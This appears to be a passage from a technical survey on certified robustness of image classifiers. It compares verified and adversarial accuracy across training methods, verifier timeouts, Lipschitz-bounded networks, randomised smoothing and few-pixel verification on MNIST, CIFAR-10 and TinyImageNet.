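Plain IBP, the oldest method in the table, has the highest verified accuracy at radius 0.3, by two images out of 10,000. Kaulen and colleagues obtained this result with 300 seconds per image instead of the usual 1,000. They suspect that IBP-based training has reached a barrier on this benchmark and advise caution about small reported gains.

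On TinyImageNet, researchers usually test networks at the small radius of 1/255. In results published in 2021, IBP reached 25.92% ordinary accuracy and 17.87% verified accuracy. MTL-IBP reached 37.56% and 26.09% in 2023, and a network from the search by Kaulen and colleagues reached 39.75% and 30.67% in 2026. As with the 2/255 results on CIFAR-10, verified accuracy improved most when training began to combine attacks with bounds.

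### What holds back the 2026 networks

The competition networks show how much of the remaining shortfall is due to the verifier. The table uses the 1,000-second α,β-CROWN runs that Ladner and colleagues report for all six networks on the full test sets. The refuted share, the ranges and the hours are calculated from the reported accuracies and timeouts.

| Images and radius | Network | Misclassified | Refuted | Undecided | True robust accuracy | Time spent on timeouts |
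|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 16.46% | 10.92% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% | 183 h |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 14.63% | 10.76% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% | 398 h |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 42.81% | 20.36% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% | 37 h |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 42.26% | 21.82% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% | 37 h |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 58.79% | 11.04% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% | 66 h |
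| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 58.11% | 9.53% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% | 111 h |

These ranges assume that the network correctly classifies the unaltered version of every image that timed out. If it misclassifies some of them, the upper ends would be lower. The assumption is very likely right, because a misclassified image is already a counterexample, and α,β-CROWN looks for counterexamples before it starts to split the problem. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes this order in tests on CIFAR and TinyImageNet networks with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters.

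Raising CNN-7's verified accuracy by much at 8/255 would require a different network, because even a perfect verifier would make almost no difference. Of the images not verified, the network misclassifies two thirds even without a perturbation, about 2% are undecided, and the rest have a known counterexample.

At 2/255, undecided images make up 19% of the shortfall for CNN-7 and 36% for the wider version. The wider network classifies more images correctly and has fewer refuted images, but it has more than twice as many timeouts. If the same share of timed-out images is safe on both networks, the wider one is more robust when that share exceeds 74%, because its timeouts are 7.75 points higher and its verified accuracy is 5.76 points lower.

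Some evidence suggests that the share is high. In the tests in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, α,β-CROWN found all its counterexamples in the initial attack and none by splitting. An image for which the attack finds no counterexample is therefore probably robust. The evidence is incomplete, though, because a counterexample that both the attack and splitting miss would show up only as a timeout.

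In a preliminary experiment on network width and depth, Kaulen and colleagues searched for good training settings at 2/255 for five designs, including narrower, wider, shallower and deeper versions of CNN-7. They verified the selected networks with a limit of 300 seconds per image. The wide design did very well overall, but for SABR, the standard CNN-7 produced more than half of the best trade-offs, especially those with high verified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues warn that the short time limit may favour smaller networks.

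Narrowing the ranges would take a lot of computing time. The 2,994 timeouts on the six networks used about 830 hours. With a limit of 10,000 seconds, the same images could take up to 7,500 hours more.

### The gap to adversarial accuracy

The best adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is about 74%, roughly twice the best verified accuracy of a ReLU network. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey, credits the 74% to Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained on 300 million images from a generative model. The two figures belong to different networks, so the 38-point difference between them does not measure how weak current proofs are.

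*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* lets us split the gap into parts because it tests both each AD-CERT network and its teacher with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. The teacher is also a CNN-7, but it was trained only on adversarial examples.

| Network at 8/255 | Measure | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | proved safe | 35.84% |
| AD-CERT | survives AutoAttack | 36.69% |
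| Its teacher | survives AutoAttack | 41.99% |
| Best network of Bartoldson and colleagues | survives attacks | about 74% |

Missing proofs for the AD-CERT network account for less than one point of the gap, and the difference between that network and its teacher accounts for another five. The remaining 32 points come from larger networks, more training images and more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues' training run took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations, at least several hundred times as many as a five-hour run on a single Titan V GPU.

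As with the adversarially trained networks in CTBench, the verifier proved none of the first ten images safe on the teacher, although attacks fail on 42% of the test set. Much of that 42%, and of the 74%, may well be truly robust. A verifier that could handle such networks would raise the record at 8/255 without any new training method.

The same comparison at the other radii shows where training for verification costs the most.

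| Images and radius | AD-CERT, proved | AD-CERT, survives AutoAttack | Teacher, survives AutoAttack | Ordinary accuracy, AD-CERT / teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.53% | 98.55% | 98.97% | 99.25% / 99.47% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.98% | 94.64% | 93.83% | 98.85% / 99.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 65.08% | 68.39% | 72.41% | 79.21% / 88.67% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.84% | 36.69% | 41.99% | 53.69% / 73.55% |
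| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 28.19% | 31.14% | 33.16% | 40.06% / 46.78% |

On MNIST, certified training reduces accuracy very little. At radius 0.1, the number of images proven robust is only two below the number that withstand the attack, and at 0.3 the AD-CERT network withstands AutoAttack better than its teacher. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the main loss is in accuracy on unperturbed images, where AD-CERT is almost 20 points below its teacher.

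More computation alone will not raise adversarial accuracy much further. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a curve to their results that levels off near 90%. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, the curve implies that closing the remaining gap to that level would take about 10^30 operations, a billion times as many as the current record used.

### Verified radii of single images

Finding the largest safe radius of an image by binary search takes several verifier runs. Each proof halves the remaining range of radii, while a counterexample often removes more than half because the altered image may be closer to the original than the tested radius.

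Five runs therefore reduce a range of 16/255 to 0.5/255. Runs near the true limit are the hardest and the ones that time out, because the smallest margin in the box is close to zero and the bounds have to be almost exact to prove anything. If the verifier treats a timeout as a failed proof and continues with smaller radii, the final radius is still sound but may be too low. The closest known counterexample then gives a separate upper limit.

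Five runs of up to 1,000 seconds each can take 83 minutes per image, or almost 14,000 hours for a test set of 10,000 images. It therefore makes sense to narrow the range with an attack and CROWN first, and to use branch and bound only for the last one or two steps.

A fixed grid of radii is simpler when the bounds take only milliseconds. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses one to measure a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with CROWN-IBP for radius 8/255. The grid runs from 0 to 10/255 in steps of 1/255, followed by 12, 14 and 16/255. For each image, the program computes CROWN-IBP bounds at these radii and keeps the largest radius at which the bounds on all nine margins are positive. The true limit can be much higher because the grid is coarse and the bounds are loose.

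Verified accuracy, measured for one network at many radii, gives the distribution of that network's verified radii. If 70% of the images are verified at 1/255 and 60% at 2/255, then 10% have a verified radius between the two. This subtraction is valid only within a single network. It can't be applied to the two competition networks, which have verified accuracies of 66.04% at 2/255 and 35.49% at 8/255, because each was trained for a different radius.

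### ℓ∞-distance networks

The verified radius is easy to compute for some networks because their design limits how fast the scores can change. For example, an ℓ∞-distance neuron stores one reference value w_i for each input x_i and outputs the largest difference |x_i − w_i| plus a constant, instead of computing a weighted sum. With inputs 0.5 and 0.2, reference values 0.1 and 0.9, and a constant of 0, the differences are 0.4 and 0.7, so the output is 0.7. If each input changes by at most 0.1, each difference also changes by at most 0.1, and the output stays between 0.6 and 0.8.

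A change of at most ε in every input therefore changes the output by at most ε. The same holds in every later layer, so each score moves by at most ε and each margin by at most 2ε. An image whose smallest margin is m is safe for every radius below m/2. At a radius of 8/255, a margin above 0.063 is enough to prove the image safe. The network has no unstable neurons to split, and verification takes one forward pass.

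SortNet generalises this neuron by sorting the differences by size and adding them up with weights whose absolute values total at most 1. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* compares SortNet with the ReLU networks.

| Images and radius | SortNet | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.01% / 98.14% | 99.25% / 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.46% / 93.40% | 98.85% / 93.98% |
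| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.72% / 56.94% | 79.21% / 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.84% / 40.39% | 53.69% / 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.69% / 18.18% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

SortNet has the highest verified accuracy overall at 8/255, 4.55 points above the best ReLU network, and its ordinary accuracy is also slightly higher. At 2/255, it is eight points behind. This is probably because SortNet's scores cannot change quickly on any image or in any direction. The scores of a ReLU network trained for a small radius can change quickly where this does no harm, and branch and bound can still prove the network safe. At 8/255, certified training has to restrict ReLU networks so heavily that they lose this advantage.

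The 36% barrier that Kaulen and colleagues describe applies to ReLU networks with IBP-based training. The lead also shows that it is not a limit of the CIFAR-10 images themselves.

### Lipschitz-bounded networks and the ℓ2 norm

The same idea works for other measures of change, such as the ℓ2 norm, which is the straight-line distance, or the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A network is 1-Lipschitz in this norm if two images at distance r produce score vectors at most r apart. Designers achieve this by restricting every layer so that it never increases distances. Because a margin is the difference of two scores, it can change by at most √2 · r, so an image with smallest margin m has a verified radius of at least m/√2.

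ℓ2 and ℓ∞ radii are not directly comparable. At ℓ2 radius 0.25, an attacker may change one CIFAR-10 pixel value by 0.25, or all 3,072 values by 0.0045 each. A proof at that radius therefore covers an ℓ∞ box of radius only 1.15/255 (0.0045). Covering an ℓ∞ box of radius 8/255 would take an ℓ2 radius of 1.74.

Extra training data helps these networks much as it helps adversarial training. *Lipschitz Thinking* reports that verified accuracy rises steadily with the number of generated images, by up to eight points in some cases. The survey cites measurements by Prach and Lampert in which doubling the CIFAR-10 training set added about five points. At that rate, a gain of ten points requires four times as much data and a gain of twenty requires sixteen times as much, so according to the survey this probably cannot continue indefinitely.

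### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can give guarantees for networks of any size and design, because it uses only their outputs. It turns an existing network into a smoothed classifier, which adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most frequent class.

If the network gives this class with probability p, a small shift of the image can lower p only slightly. No ℓ2 change smaller than

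R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For p = 0.5 the radius is zero.

The exact value of p is unknown, so the method estimates it from samples. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* uses σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and proceeds as follows:

1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies and pick the most frequent class.
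2. Run it on 10,000 new noisy copies and count how often this class appears.
3. Compute a lower limit for p that is wrong with a probability of at most 0.001.
4. If the limit is below 0.5, give no answer. Otherwise, insert it into the formula.

The paper measures verified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, which requires a lower limit of 0.841. To reach that limit, about 8,520 of the 10,000 copies must agree. The largest possible radius is 0.80, when all 10,000 agree and the lower limit is 0.9993. With 1,000 copies, which the paper uses for some CIFAR-100 experiments, the largest possible radius is 0.62.

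An ℓ2 radius of 0.80 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 3.7/255, so these settings cannot certify any image at 8/255. More noise would increase the radius but make the noisy copies harder to classify.

Unlike a verifier's proof, the guarantee is statistical and applies only to the smoothed classifier. With an error probability of 0.001 per image, up to ten false certificates can be expected in a test set of 10,000. Anyone relying on the guarantee has to deploy the smoothed classifier and run the network many times for each answer. The original network may still have adversarial examples within the radius.

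### Changing only a few pixels

The ℓ0 norm counts how many pixels differ, no matter by how much. An attacker allowed to change five pixels may turn five black pixels white but must leave the others alone. A proof at ℓ∞ radius 0.3 does not cover such an attack, because a single pixel can change by 1, and an ℓ0 proof does not cover faint noise over the whole image.

An MNIST image has about 2.4 × 10^12 sets of five pixels, so checking them all at one millisecond per set would take 76 years. Bound propagation can check the sets together. CROWN gives a linear lower bound on the margin. Because the bound is linear, the most that changing k pixels can lower it is the sum of the k largest drops that single pixels can cause.

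*FocusBranch*, published in November 2026, adds branch and bound over sets of pixels. Suppose an image has four pixels, the linear bound is 0.85 before any change, and changing the pixels lowers it by 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively. With a budget of two pixels, the worst pair lowers the bound to −0.05, so the first attempt fails. The verifier then makes one subproblem per pixel, in which that pixel must be among those changed. For pixel 3, the worst case is 0.85 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.05, which proves the subproblem. For pixel 4, the bound is higher still. The subproblems for pixels 1 and 2 fail only because both include the pair of pixels 1 and 2, so the verifier has just that one of the six possible pairs left to examine.

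The method's second kind of split requires a certain number of the changed pixels to lie in a larger group. It covers many sets at once and works well when the bounds are tight enough for large groups. Before the search, FocusBranch samples subproblems of different sizes, measures how often and how fast it can prove them, and chooses the starting point with the lowest predicted time. If a set of exactly k pixels remains unproved, a mixed-integer solver decides it.

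The experiments cover 13 small networks, mostly for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. They ran on a server with four H100 GPUs, with a time limit of 30 minutes per image for all but the largest network. The table shows results for three MNIST networks on 100 images each. The first number is how many images FocusBranch proved safe, and the second is how many were correctly classified and had no known counterexample.

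| Network | 3 pixels | 4 pixels | 5 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 1,000 neurons | 91 of 91 | 81 of 82 | 47 of 68 | 13 of 59 |
| Same design, retrained for few-pixel changes | 89 of 89 | 80 of 80 | 61 of 70 | 29 of 60 |
| Convolutional, 3,604 neurons | 84 of 84 | 74 of 74 | 67 of 67 | 55 of 62 |

Each row shows the distribution of verified radii for one network. On the convolutional network, 55 images have a verified radius of at least six pixels, 12 of exactly five, 7 of four and 10 of three. At radii up to five pixels, the verified accuracy equals the upper limit, so it is the true robust accuracy on these images.

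As in the ℓ∞ results, retraining made the fully connected network easier to verify without making it measurably harder to attack. At six pixels, attacks fail on 59 images for one network and 60 for the other, but FocusBranch proved more than twice as many images safe on the retrained network.

FocusBranch proved 641 of 740 candidate images safe across the 11 networks tested at five pixels. The strongest earlier verifier, CoVerD+top-t-GP, proved 375, and its predecessor CoVerD proved 100. FocusBranch leads partly because it runs subproblems in batches, which CoVerD+top-t-GP cannot do.

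CIFAR-10 remains much harder, partly because each changed pixel has three colour values. On a convolutional network with 4,852 neurons, *FocusBranch* reports results for only ten images, with up to three changed pixels. The network classified nine correctly, and five of those had no known counterexample. FocusBranch proved four of those five safe.
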